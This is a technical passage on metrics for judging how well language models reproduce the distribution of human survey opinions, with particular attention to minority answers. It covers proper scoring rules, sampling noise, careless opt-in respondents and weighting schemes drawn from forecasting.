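Measuring in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person, helps show what went wrong. On the World Values Survey, the ratio in this direction was only 0.72 for Llama-3.3-70B, although its coverage gap was 1.28. Its simulated respondents clustered around typical people and omitted unusual ones. Qwen3.5-9B had a ratio of 1.21 on the election survey because it produced respondents unlike any real person in the sample.

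Simulating more respondents reduces the gaps only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, three of the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

The respondent coverage gap can miss small minorities because it uses the distance that covers 95% of people, regardless of how far away the remaining 5% are. A model could fail to simulate a distinct group of 4% of the population and still score close to 1. Raising the percentile would expose that group, but would make the score more sensitive to a few odd respondents. The evidence so far also comes from only two US surveys.

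### Minority opinions in summaries of deliberations

Organisers of public consultations can use language models to condense thousands of written comments into one summary. A summary has no probabilities to compare with the share of people who hold each opinion, so evaluators check which opinions it covers. For example, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from crowd discussions, groups similar ones and uses a model to judge which groups a response expresses.

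Summaries seem to represent minority opinions modestly less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Language models summarised the opinions, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Every language model's summaries scored lower for people who believed their opinion differed from most Americans' than for everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that an algorithm identified as unusual scored on average 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen opinions differed from the rest by no more than 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

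For scale, the best and worst of the 18 models in the study were 0.07 apart on an overall quality score. However, the scoring model is fairly rough, with a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings.

The study's two groups, people who saw themselves as a minority and people whose opinions an algorithm flagged as unusual, hardly overlapped, and neither corresponds exactly to people who give a minority answer. Many in the first group were unsure and wrote things that others had also written. On tariffs, the algorithm searched for unusual opinions within each side of the debate, so it could flag someone who supported the majority position for a rare reason. A summary can easily lose either kind of opinion, but the study doesn't directly measure what happens to a position that 5% of people hold.

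Comparing the wording of summaries may not reveal that minority views are missing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that summarising systems may suppress these views even when their summaries are similar in meaning. Asking a model to work out how common each opinion is before it writes can help, though less reliably with smaller models.

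Human writers also leave views out, so they are a useful baseline. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated the lawmakers of six Swiss parties debating 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. Statements that a language model wrote to bridge the lawmakers' views generally covered more of a party's internal viewpoints than the party's own press release did, even when the statements were limited to 200 tokens. This evidence is limited because the test left out any view the model failed to simulate, and because a press release is usually meant to present one party line.

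Good average coverage may not be enough for a minority in a particular discussion. The Habermas machine is an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to agree on. A 2024 study found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but only on average across its experiments. The mediator's voting rule can still let a slight majority override a minority, so *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for a selection method that guarantees minorities some influence every time.

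## Judging a model against a limited sample of people

The examples so far have treated the residents' shares as known. A real evaluation samples a limited number of people, and the share who give each answer differs from the population's by chance. Suppose a pollster asks ten randomly chosen residents the car-free streets question. In 60% of such samples, nobody wants to keep current access, although 5% of residents do. A model that gives the true 5% then looks worse on that answer than a model that gives zero.

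This bad luck averages out over many questions under forward KL, but not under total variation (TV). Under TV, a model that omits a rare enough answer gets a better average score than a more accurate model, and adding questions only makes this wrong ranking more certain.

### Proper scores and k-proper divergences

The idea that separates the two metrics comes from forecasting. A scoring rule assigns a penalty, s(q, y), to forecast probabilities q when the outcome is y. If the true probabilities are p, the average penalty is s(q, p). The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower average penalty than p itself, so that s(p, p) ≤ s(q, p) for every q.

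The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is proper, but a penalty equal to the total probability given to the outcomes that didn't happen is not. If rain has a 30% chance, a forecast of q for rain has an average penalty of 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q under the second rule. This is lowest at q = 0, so the forecaster does best by ruling out rain.

Every proper scoring rule has a matching score divergence, d(q, p) = s(q, p) − s(p, p). This is the extra penalty for forecasting q when the truth is p.

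Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, extended the idea from single outcomes to samples. They call a divergence k-proper if, on average over random samples of k observations, no distribution scores better than the true one. They also prove that every score divergence is k-proper for every k. With r for the shares among k respondents, the proof has three steps:

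1. The divergence from the sample is s(q, r) − s(r, r), and s(q, r) is just the average of the respondents' individual penalties, s(q, y).
2. Each respondent is a random draw from the population, so over all possible samples s(q, r) averages to s(q, p).
3. The other term, s(r, r), doesn't contain q. The average divergence is therefore s(q, p) minus a constant, and because the rule is proper, this is lowest at q = p.

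The respondents don't have to be independent of one another. This helps with surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood.

TV, the Hellinger distance and the Wasserstein distance meet a weaker condition, which is that the true distribution scores best in the limit, as the sample grows and its shares approach the population's. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise against relying on this condition to rank models, because an evaluator can rarely tell whether a sample is large enough.

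### Why TV favours dropping a minority answer

Suppose a share p of the population says yes to a yes/no question. If the model gives yes a probability of q and a share r of the sample says yes, TV is |q − r|. Raising q slightly brings it closer to every sample share above it and further from every one below it. The average distance is therefore lowest when half the sample shares lie on each side of q, which makes q the median of r.

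The median of r is zero whenever more than half of all samples contain nobody who says yes. The chance of such a sample is (1 − p)^k, so zero is the best prediction for any answer with

p < 1 − 2^(−1/k)

| Respondents | Shares best predicted as zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 50% |
| 10 | below 6.7% |
| 20 | below 3.4% |
| 30 | below 2.3% |
| 100 | below 0.7% |
| 1,000 | below 0.07% |

If 5% of a population holds a view and ten people are sampled, a model that assigns the view 5% has an average total variation (TV) distance of 0.060 from the sample, while a model that assigns it zero has an average of 0.050.

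The effect is weaker with three or more answers, because the shares have to sum to one and the model can't match every median. On the car-free streets question with ten respondents, a model that gives (0.60, 0.40, 0), omitting "keep current access", has the lowest average TV, at 0.148 against 0.152 for the true shares. Error A, which moves the missing 5% to "expand broadly" instead, scores 0.153, so omitting an answer doesn't always improve the score.

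The problem is negligible for whole populations. The Pew surveys behind OpinionQA have thousands of respondents each, which puts the limit at about 0.03% or lower. The limit is much higher for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models with groups that share up to three traits and accepted any group with at least 20 respondents. They note that a single Pew survey contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. In a group of thirty, TV gives a better score to a model that drops any "yes" with a true share below 2.3%. Evaluations that focus most on small groups therefore use the samples on which TV is least reliable about rare answers.

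### The same test for the other metrics

When a dataset has one respondent per question, the TV, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon (JS) and Wasserstein distances all favour a model that always gives the majority answer, because they satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a minority share p of people says yes and the model predicts the distribution q. The average distance is p × d(q, yes) + (1 − p) × d(q, no). Since p is less than half, this is at least p × [d(q, yes) + d(q, no)], which by the triangle inequality is at least p × d(yes, no). A model that always says no reaches this minimum exactly. Nie and colleagues counted the triangle inequality as an advantage of the JS distance, but here it is a drawback.

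The next table shows which prediction has the lowest average score on a yes/no question.

| | 1 respondent, true share 30% | 1 respondent, true share 5% | 10 respondents, true share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JS distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 16% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| JS divergence | 18% | 0.0002% | 2.7% |
| Alpha divergence, α = 0.1 | 28% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Forward KL | 30% | 5% | 5% |
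| Squared error | 30% | 5% | 5% |

With ten respondents, the choice between JS divergence and JS distance changes which model scores best. If 5% of people hold a view, a model that assigns it 2.5% does best on the divergence, while a model that assigns it zero does best on the distance. The average distance is 0.10 for the model that assigns zero and 0.14 for one that assigns the true 5%.

The Hellinger distance is one of the cases in the paper on climate models. When the true share is 25%, a model that gives 10% has a lower average distance than one that gives 25%, for samples of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10. For a single observation, the average is 0.377 for the model that gives 10%, 0.451 for the one that gives 25%, and 0.25 for a model that gives zero.

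The alpha divergence with α = 0.1 nearly passes. An evaluator who wants a finite score and a heavy penalty for omissions loses little by using it, even on small samples.

#### Which direction of KL passes

Of the two directions of KL, only forward KL is a score divergence, meaning a model's average score minus the average score the true human distribution would get. Under the logarithmic score, the model's average is its cross-entropy and the true distribution's average is the entropy of the human answers. Subtracting the second from the first gives forward KL. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the formula with the model's shares in the numerator, which is reverse KL, but the logarithmic score they derive it from gives forward KL.

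Suppose 5% of people give a particular answer and the sample has ten respondents. In 60% of samples nobody gives that answer, and reverse KL is then infinite for the truthful model. A model that omits the answer gets an infinite reverse KL only if all ten respondents give it, which has a chance of about one in ten trillion. Under forward KL, the truthful model's score is always finite, and the model that omits the answer gets an infinite score in the 40% of samples that include it.

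A floor of 0.01 changes this slightly. The best prediction for a true share of 5% falls to 4.1%, and for any answer rarer than about 1% it is zero.

#### Squared error

The squared error, also called the Brier divergence, is the sum of (q − p)² over the answers. Its average over samples is

sum of (q − p)² + sum of p(1 − p)/k

The second term is the noise in the sample. It is the same for every model, so it can't change their order on average.

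However, errors A and B both have a squared error of 0.005, because each is off by five points on two answers. Being k-proper ensures that omitting an answer never pays on average. It doesn't determine how heavy the penalty is, and squared error puts a very small penalty on rare answers. (Forecasters have long argued over whether the logarithmic or the quadratic score treats rare outcomes better.)

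### Ordered answers

On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between cumulative shares, so the median argument applies at every boundary between answers. It applies exactly for any number of answers, because the medians of the cumulative shares never decrease along the scale and so form a valid distribution. The model with the lowest average distance assigns zero probability to either end answer if that answer's share is below 1 − 2^(−1/k).

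In the earlier five-point question, the true shares are (0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10). With one respondent, the best prediction puts everyone in the middle. With five, it is (0, 0.40, 0.20, 0.40, 0), which leaves out both strong answers. The average distance between this prediction and the sample, divided by the length of the scale, is 0.134, compared with 0.147 for the true shares.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found the same bias on a continuous scale. If the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and there is one observation, a prediction of exactly one half has an average distance of 1/4 from the observation, compared with 1/3 for the true distribution. In their simulations, a prediction concentrated on k evenly spaced points scored better than the true distribution for all sample sizes up to 25. They conclude that the metric favors models with too little spread. Language models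 that simulate survey respondents often have this fault, so an evaluator using this metric with small samples could easily miss it.

The remedy is to square the gaps:

D = sum over boundaries of (F_q − F_p)²

where F is the cumulative share up to each boundary. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call the continuous version the integrated quadratic distance. It is the score divergence of the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for forecasts of quantities such as temperature, and so it is k-proper for every k. It also keeps the main attraction of the Wasserstein distance. If everyone gives one answer and the model always gives another, both distances equal the number of steps between them.

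Error A has a squared cumulative distance of 0.005 and error B has 0.0025, the same two-to-one ratio as before. But squaring breaks the tie between the model that turned every strong answer into a mild one and the model that moved 5% of people from one end of the scale to the other. The first now scores 0.02 and the second 0.01, because a few large gaps count more than many small ones.

The drawback is that rare answers count for even less. Moving a share e by d steps adds d × e², so moving a 1% share to the neighbouring answer adds only 0.0001. An evaluator can partly offset this by weighting the boundaries differently, and the distance stays k-proper as long as the weights are fixed in advance. Multiplying the squared gaps at the two outermost boundaries by four raises the scores in the last example to 0.08 and 0.025. Small shares are still squared whatever the weights, so an evaluator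 worried about a 1% answer should still check separately whether the model gives it.

### Sampling the model's answers too

When q also comes from a sample, even squared error can favour omission. If an evaluator asks a model the same yes/no question m times, the average squared error for each answer, leaving aside noise in the human shares, is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/m

The second term, unlike the noise in the human sample, depends on the model, and it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. The total is lowest at q = 0 when a minority answer's share is below 1/(2m), which is 5% for ten draws and 0.5% for a hundred. Some published evaluations draw only ten answers per question.

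The evaluator can correct for the second term by subtracting v(1 − v)/(m − 1) for each answer, where v is the share of the m draws that gave that answer. On average, this removes the term exactly. Token probabilities and stated percentages don't need the correction, since the evaluator reads them directly.

Doudkin calculated the size of this noise in simulated panels. For an answer with a true share of 50%, a panel of 500 independent simulated respondents would be off by about 1.8 percentage points on average, even if every respondent answered with the right probability. But the 500 respondents in a panel came from as few as 57 distinct prompts, and a panel of 57 independent respondents would be off by 5.3 points. By the same formula, an answer with a true share of 5% would be off by 0.8 points with 500 respondents and by 2.3 points with 57, which is almost half its share.

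### Sampling error in a small share

A k-proper metric keeps sampling noise from biasing the average, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the human share of a rare answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 respondents give an answer. The recorded share is 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. Survey weights widen the interval. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that weighting roughly halved the effective size of the Pew samples they used. With 500 effective respondents, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so a model that assigns the answer a 1% probability is within two standard errors of the recorded share.

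In smaller samples, an answer that 2% of the population would give often doesn't appear. The chance of missing it is 13% with 100 respondents and 55% with 30. Even if none of 100 respondents gives an answer, up to about 3% of the population could still hold that view. An evaluator who treats every answer missing from the sample as a model error will sometimes penalise the model for correctly including a view that people hold.

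Wu and Bodhwani recommend that evaluators carry this uncertainty through to the final score instead of treating each percentage as exact. They also ask evaluators to include the number of respondents whenever they report distances for small groups, and to repeat the analysis under other plausible weightings. Question wording, answer order and survey date also add uncertainty, because they shift the share of respondents who choose each answer.

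Some benchmarks deal with the problem by leaving small groups out. Hu and colleagues found that only five of SimBench's 20 datasets had enough participants to give reliable answer shares for people with one trait, such as an age band. They left out groups that combine traits, such as women aged 30 to 49, because the samples would be too noisy. This is reasonable, but it means a good SimBench score is no evidence about such groups.

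### Comparing people with people

Comparing two samples of people is the most direct way to see how much of a score is noise. Rennard and Xypolopoulos split the respondents in each group into two random halves and calculated the TV between the halves.

| Traits that define the group | TV between two halves of the group | GPT-4o mini's TV from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.238 |
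| 3 | 0.147 | 0.269 |

The model's error seems to grow as more traits define each group, but the groups also get smaller, which increases the sampling noise. After allowing for this noise, the study found that the error hardly changes with the number of traits.

The split-half figures overstate the noise in a model's score by a factor of about two. Each half has only half the respondents, which raises the noise by a factor of √2, and both sides of the comparison are noisy, which raises it by another √2. A model that states percentages is compared with the whole group and adds no sampling noise of its own. A perfect model would therefore score about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07 on groups like these, and most of GPT-4o mini's error does not come from sampling noise.

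They also give a formula for the TV that a perfect model should expect. A normally distributed error has an average size of about 0.8 times its standard error, so, after halving the sum as TV does,

expected TV ≈ 0.4 × sum over answers of √(p(1 − p)/k)

For the car-free streets question, this is 0.047 with 100 respondents and 0.015 with 1,000. With 100 respondents, a model that matches the population exactly would score almost as badly as errors A and B, which each had a TV of 0.05 from the true shares.

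Noise of this size can produce false findings about rare groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's uncorrected results seemed to show that models are worst at simulating people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists. For that group the raw TV was 0.277, of which they attribute 0.099 to noise. The remaining 0.178 is lower than the average error for typical groups. After they subtracted the expected noise for every group, unusual groups were no harder to simulate than common ones. They suspect that noise also explains some earlier reports that models simulate unusual groups less accurately.

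Subtracting noise from TV is only approximate because an absolute difference, unlike a squared error, doesn't split into a true part and a noise part. For each answer, the evaluator can subtract r(1 − r)/(k − 1) from the squared error, and the result equals the model's true squared error on average. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divide by k instead, which leaves a little noise in the smallest groups. This is a good reason to report squared error for small groups alongside the evaluator's preferred metric.

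A model can score higher than the agreement between two human samples, though some papers treat that agreement as the best possible score. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its respondents in half 1,000 times and checked whether the halves ranked the survey questions in the same order. For a measure related to ideology, the halves correlated at 0.35 with each other, while a fine-tuned model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with a half. The paper explains that a prediction has no sampling noise of its own. A noise-free prediction could reach about 0.59, the square root of 0.35, so the model was still below the limit.

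Sample sizes also matter. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) held back 53 people from its human sample and scored them as if they were simulated respondents. They got about 0.83 on its composite score, which the paper uses as a ceiling for models. But each model supplied 100 simulated respondents, and 100 people would probably have scored higher than 53. A fair comparison uses as many held-back people as simulated respondents. It can also show how often a human sample lacks an answer by chance, which gives a baseline for judging a model's missing answers.

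One respondent can still be strong evidence that a model has omitted a view. If a model correctly gives an answer a probability of 0.01%, the chance that anyone in a sample of thirty gives that answer is about 0.3%. Forward KL's large penalty reflects this reasoning, which assumes that the respondent meant the answer.

### Respondents who don't mean their answers

Many surveys recruit people through online advertisements or email lists and pay them a small reward. Some respondents to these opt-in surveys click through as fast as they can. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents in the United States four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no.

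| Claim | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Uses Fizzypress, an invented social network | 6% |
| Received money in 2023 from an agency that closed in 1920 | 9% |
| Has visited the International Space Station | 10% |
| Has served on a Polar-class icebreaker | 8% |

18% said yes to at least one of them. So in a survey like this, 6% to 10% of answers can be "yes" even if the true share is zero.

The errors are largest for rare views and among young and Hispanic respondents. In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* repeated the question on a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses, and 3% agreed. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who described themselves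 as Hispanic. Insincere respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because these groups are in demand and claiming membership gets them past screening questions. An evaluator who uses opt-in data to test how well a model simulates young or Hispanic adults may instead measure how well it simulates people who falsely claim to belong to those groups.

Metrics that penalize omissions most heavily are distorted most when a survey overstates a minority view. Suppose a model gives 3% to the Holocaust statement and the evaluator compares it with the opt-in figure of 20%. The model is accurate, but its forward KL is 0.23 nats, nearly forty times that of error B, while a model that gives 20% gets a perfect score. For the submarine licence, a model that sensibly gives 0.01% has a forward KL of 0.74 nats among respondents under 30, while TV is only 0.12. Checks for missing answers also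 fail here, because they flag a neglected minority of 12% that doesn't exist.

On questions with several answers, insincere respondents tend to pick those near the top of the list. In Mercer's survey, putting an answer first raised its share by an average of seven points across 13 questions. If a survey always lists a rare answer first, most of that answer's recorded share may therefore come from careless responses. Randomising the order spreads these responses across all the answers but doesn't remove them. If 18% of respondents picked at random among five answers, an answer that nobody holds would still get 3.6%.

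Screening helps if it removes insincere respondents and keeps sincere ones. Before screening, 7% of the sample said yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, several of them about uncommon characteristics. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this share to 1% and reduced the average effect of answer order from seven points to three. A commercial prescreening service did about as well but flagged nearly half the sample. Matching respondents to a voter register removed 64% of the sample and made the data worse, raising the share of habitual yes-sayers to 12%. Many sincere people had declined to give their names and addresses. Matching also removes people who aren't registered to vote, which gives an evaluator looking for minority views another reason to avoid such a strict filter.

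Probability panels, which recruit people at random, have far fewer insincere respondents than opt-in samples. In a 2023 Pew study, between 1% and 2% of panel members said yes to ten or more of 16 questions, compared with 8% of opt-in respondents. But even when 1% or 2% of a probability panel answers yes to a question, most of those answers could come from people who say yes to everything. An evaluator can check how those respondents answered other questions. If they also claim several other unlikely things, the rare answer probably isn't a view that a model should have to represent. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling points out that some people now use AI to fake survey responses at scale, which may be making insincere answers harder to detect.

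An answer given by 5% of 1,000 probability panel members is fairly reliable. Before weighting, its confidence interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%, well above the share that habitual yes-sayers could explain. A 2% answer from the same panel needs the extra check, and a 5% "yes" from an unscreened opt-in survey is too weak a basis for penalising a model that omits that answer.

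## What forecasting teaches about scoring rare outcomes

Forecasters of storms, earthquakes and recessions have long had to score predictions of rare events. Two standard scores are the logarithmic score and the quadratic score, also called the Brier score after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Both are proper, which means forecasters can't improve their average score by departing from the true probabilities. When the outcomes are survey answers, the logarithmic score leads to forward KL and the Brier score to squared error. Forward KL is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that some people chose, while the squared error for that answer is only the square of the share who chose it.

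Suppose a model assigns zero probability to an answer that 5% of people give and adds that 5% to one other answer. The logarithmic penalty is infinite. The Brier penalty is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, because two answers are each off by 0.05.

| True share of the answer | Forward KL if the model gives a tenth of it | Forward KL if the model omits it | Squared error if the model omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
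| 5% | 0.071 | infinite | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.014 | infinite | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | infinite | 0.000002 |

When an answer becomes ten times rarer, the squared error for omitting it falls by a factor of 100, but forward KL falls only by a factor of about 10 if the model keeps understating the answer in the same proportion.

*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) compares two forecasters of an event that happens one time in ten. One always gives it a probability of zero and the other always gives 25%. The first gets the better Brier score because its error is 10 percentage points rather than 15. Jewson calls the forecast of zero "a disaster", since the event it rules out keeps happening, and recommends that forecasters stop using the Brier score. That advice seems right for simulating respondents, since reweighting can't recover a missing group. It is less convincing for estimating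 opinion, where an error of 10 points is better than one of 15.

Each of the two scores suits a different way of acting on a forecast. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), a paper on medical risk prediction, explains that the Brier score averages the loss from wrong decisions over every threshold from 0 to 1, weighting each equally. For example, many councils might each hold a hearing if the share of residents who object exceeds a threshold, which varies by council. If the true share is 10%, a forecast of zero misleads only councils with thresholds below 10%, while a forecast of 25% misleads those in the wider range between 10% and 25%.

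The logarithmic score gives a threshold c a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], which grows without limit as c approaches zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) argues that the penalty should fit the task, and suggests the Brier score when overconfidence is less dangerous.

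### Selten's case for the quadratic score

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, wanted a way to compare theories that give probabilities for the results of experiments. He proved that only the quadratic score, up to a change of scale, meets four conditions:

- Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the score.
- Adding an outcome to which the forecast gives zero probability doesn't change the score of any other outcome.
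- Only the true probabilities get the best average score.
- The average loss from forecasting q when p is true equals the average loss from forecasting p when q is true.

The logarithmic score meets the first three conditions and fails the last, which Selten called neutrality. Forward KL is infinite if a model omits a view that 5% of people hold, but only 0.05 if it gives 5% to a view that nobody holds. Squared error is 0.005 in both cases.

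Neutrality suits Selten's purpose, because someone comparing two theories doesn't know in advance which is right and shouldn't use a score that favours one of them. An evaluator comparing a model with a survey has less reason to want neutrality, because the survey is the standard for judging the model.

Selten's other complaint is that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Two theories that give an outcome probabilities of 0.01% and 0.0001% make practically the same predictions, yet if the outcome occurs once, their logarithmic scores differ by 4.6, while their Brier scores differ by about 0.0002. Selten saw choosing the logarithmic score as a value judgement that such differences matter a great deal, and that a theory can never make up for giving zero probability to something that happens.

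This is a fair point about an answer that one person in ten thousand gives, which a survey of a thousand people can't measure anyway. It is much weaker for an answer that 5% of people give. An evaluator who accepts the point for tiny shares can set a minimum for the model's probabilities and still heavily penalise a model that misses a 5% answer, though the score will no longer be exactly proper.

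The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimating a rare answer more than overestimating it by the same amount. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts for a yes/no question are equally far from the true probability, the one closer to an even split gets the better average score. If 5% of people say yes, a model that gives 2% has a forward KL of 0.016 and one that gives 8% has a forward KL of 0.007, while their squared errors are identical. An evaluator worried about losing minority views would probably count this as an advantage.

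### Bickel's comparison

In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) defends the logarithmic score because it depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. With three or more outcomes, no other proper score has this property. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability over outcomes that didn't happen.

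Bickel compared logarithmic and Brier scoring on exams in a decision analysis course at Stanford University. Students gave a probability to each of four answers on 15 questions, and the logarithmic score set their marks. Over five years and 1,030 students, Brier scoring would have ranked total marks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991. Rankings could differ more on single questions. On one question, a tenth of the students would have lost at least 21% in rank. There was also one where 28% of the class would have been in a pair in which the student who gave the right answer a lower probability got an equal or higher mark.

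This objection matters less when many people have answered the same question. The average Brier penalty over respondents is the sum of (q − p)² plus a constant, so each answer has its own term and the arbitrary differences cancel. In a small dataset with one respondent per question, those differences remain, and a model can score better merely because it spread probability more evenly over the answers the respondent didn't choose.

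Logarithmic scores also have a direct meaning as evidence. If two models' total scores over a set of respondents differ by 2.3, the respondents' answers are ten times as probable under the better model. (Bickel's remaining argument concerns risk-averse people, who usually distort their reports least under the logarithmic score. It has no bearing on a model that answers without knowing how it will be scored.)

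### The forecaster's dilemma

The public tends to judge forecasters after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that if forecasters are judged only when disasters happen, they do well by always predicting one.

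They demonstrated this by simulating a quantity that is partly predictable. The first forecaster knows the predictable part and uses it perfectly, the second ignores it, and the third, an "extremist", adds 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's predictions. The table gives their average logarithmic penalties (lower is better).

| | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 1.22 | 2.30 |
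| Ignores the predictable part | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in real forecasts when they compared four models of US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. The best model over all quarters scored worse than a simple baseline when they counted only the quarters with the weakest growth. When they counted only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

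An evaluator who wants minority views to count may make the same mistake by giving extra weight to the respondents who hold them. Suppose each respondent who gives answer i counts w_i times. If s(q, i) is the penalty when a respondent gives answer i, the average penalty is the sum of w_i × p_i × s(q, i). Apart from a constant factor, this is the average penalty in a different population, whose shares are proportional to w_i × p_i. Because the score is proper, the best report is that population's distribution:

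best q_i = w_i × p_i / (sum over all answers of w_j × p_j)

If 5% of people hold a view and the evaluator counts each of them ten times, the best report for that view is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. With a logarithmic score, a model that reports 34% has an average weighted penalty of 0.93, and a model that reports the true 5% has 1.55. The best report is also 34% under the Brier score and every other strictly proper score. If the evaluator scores only the people who hold the view, the best report is 100%.

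Giving every answer the same total weight fails in the same way, although it looks fairer. The evaluator divides each respondent's weight by the share of people who gave the same answer, so w_i × p_i is 1 for every answer and the best report is an even split. On the car-free streets question, a model would score best by predicting that a third of residents want to keep current access. Ordinary survey weights don't cause this problem, because they depend on who the respondent is and bring the sample closer to the population.

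#### The same fault in training

Developers can introduce outcome weights into training without intending to. GRPO, a common method, has a model make several attempts at each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In its standard form, it also divides the rewards by their spread across those attempts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to forecast news events, shows that this division changes the forecast a proper score encourages. The spread depends on which outcome occurred, so dividing by it weights each outcome by one over the spread of rewards under that outcome.

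Dividing by the spread can greatly reduce the weight of a rare outcome. Suppose the true probability is 5%, the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 5%, and the reward is the Brier score. A small change in the forecast alters the reward 19 times as much when the rare event happens as when it doesn't. The division cuts the rare event's weight to a nineteenth of what it should be, and training pulls the model towards about 0.3%. In tests by Ye and colleagues, dividing by the spread worsened the model's probability scores but hardly affected how often its most likely outcome was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

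### Weighting thresholds instead of respondents

The repair is to fix the weights in advance and attach them to parts of the scale, so that they don't depend on what any respondent says. For ordered outcomes, the usual choice is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

twCRPS = integral over z of w(z) × (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])²

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value of z or less, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the actual outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold, the squared term is a Brier score for a yes/no question, such as whether rainfall will stay at or below 50 mm. Forecasting the true probability gives the best average score at every threshold, so it remains optimal however the thresholds are weighted. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster ranked first again when only thresholds in the top 5% of the scale counted, scoring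 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist.

On a survey scale, the integral becomes a sum over the boundaries between answers. Averaged over respondents, this sum equals the squared cumulative distance with a weight on each boundary, plus a constant. If a model omits an end answer with share e and moves that share d steps, the penalty is e² times the sum of the weights on the boundaries it crosses. With a weight of 10 on the boundary next to "keep current access" and 1 on the other, error A scores 0.0275 and error B scores 0.0025, so the ratio between them rises from two to eleven.

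If the evaluator gives zero weight to every boundary except the one next to "keep current access", error B gets a perfect score, because it has the right share for that answer and its mistakes lie elsewhere. The score is still proper, but distributions other than the true one can also achieve the best average. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) solves this by adding the ordinary score to the weighted one.

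Weighting can reverse a comparison between forecasts. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compares GraphCast, an AI weather model, with HRRR, a high-resolution physical model, over 32 months of US rainfall. When the two drew on similar areas around each weather station, HRRR had the better ordinary score up to 48 hours ahead. When only rainfall above each station's 99th percentile counted, HRRR led only for forecasts a short time ahead. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers need to know which one the evaluator made.

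### Weighting unordered answers

Answers without an order have no thresholds, but an evaluator can weight the terms of the Brier score. For a respondent who gives answer y, the penalty is

S(q, y) = sum over i of w_i × (q_i − 1[y = i])²

where 1[y = i] is 1 for the answer the respondent gave and 0 for the others. Answer i has the weight w_i for every respondent, including those who didn't give it. Without that feature, the best report would move.

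To see that the best report is still p, take one answer at a time. A share p_i of respondents give it, and for them the squared term is (1 − q_i)². For everyone else it is q_i². The average is

p_i × (1 − q_i)² + (1 − p_i) × q_i² = (q_i − p_i)² + p_i × (1 − p_i)

The average score is therefore the sum of w_i × (q_i − p_i)², plus a sum that doesn't contain q. If all the weights are positive, the first sum is zero when q = p and greater than zero otherwise.

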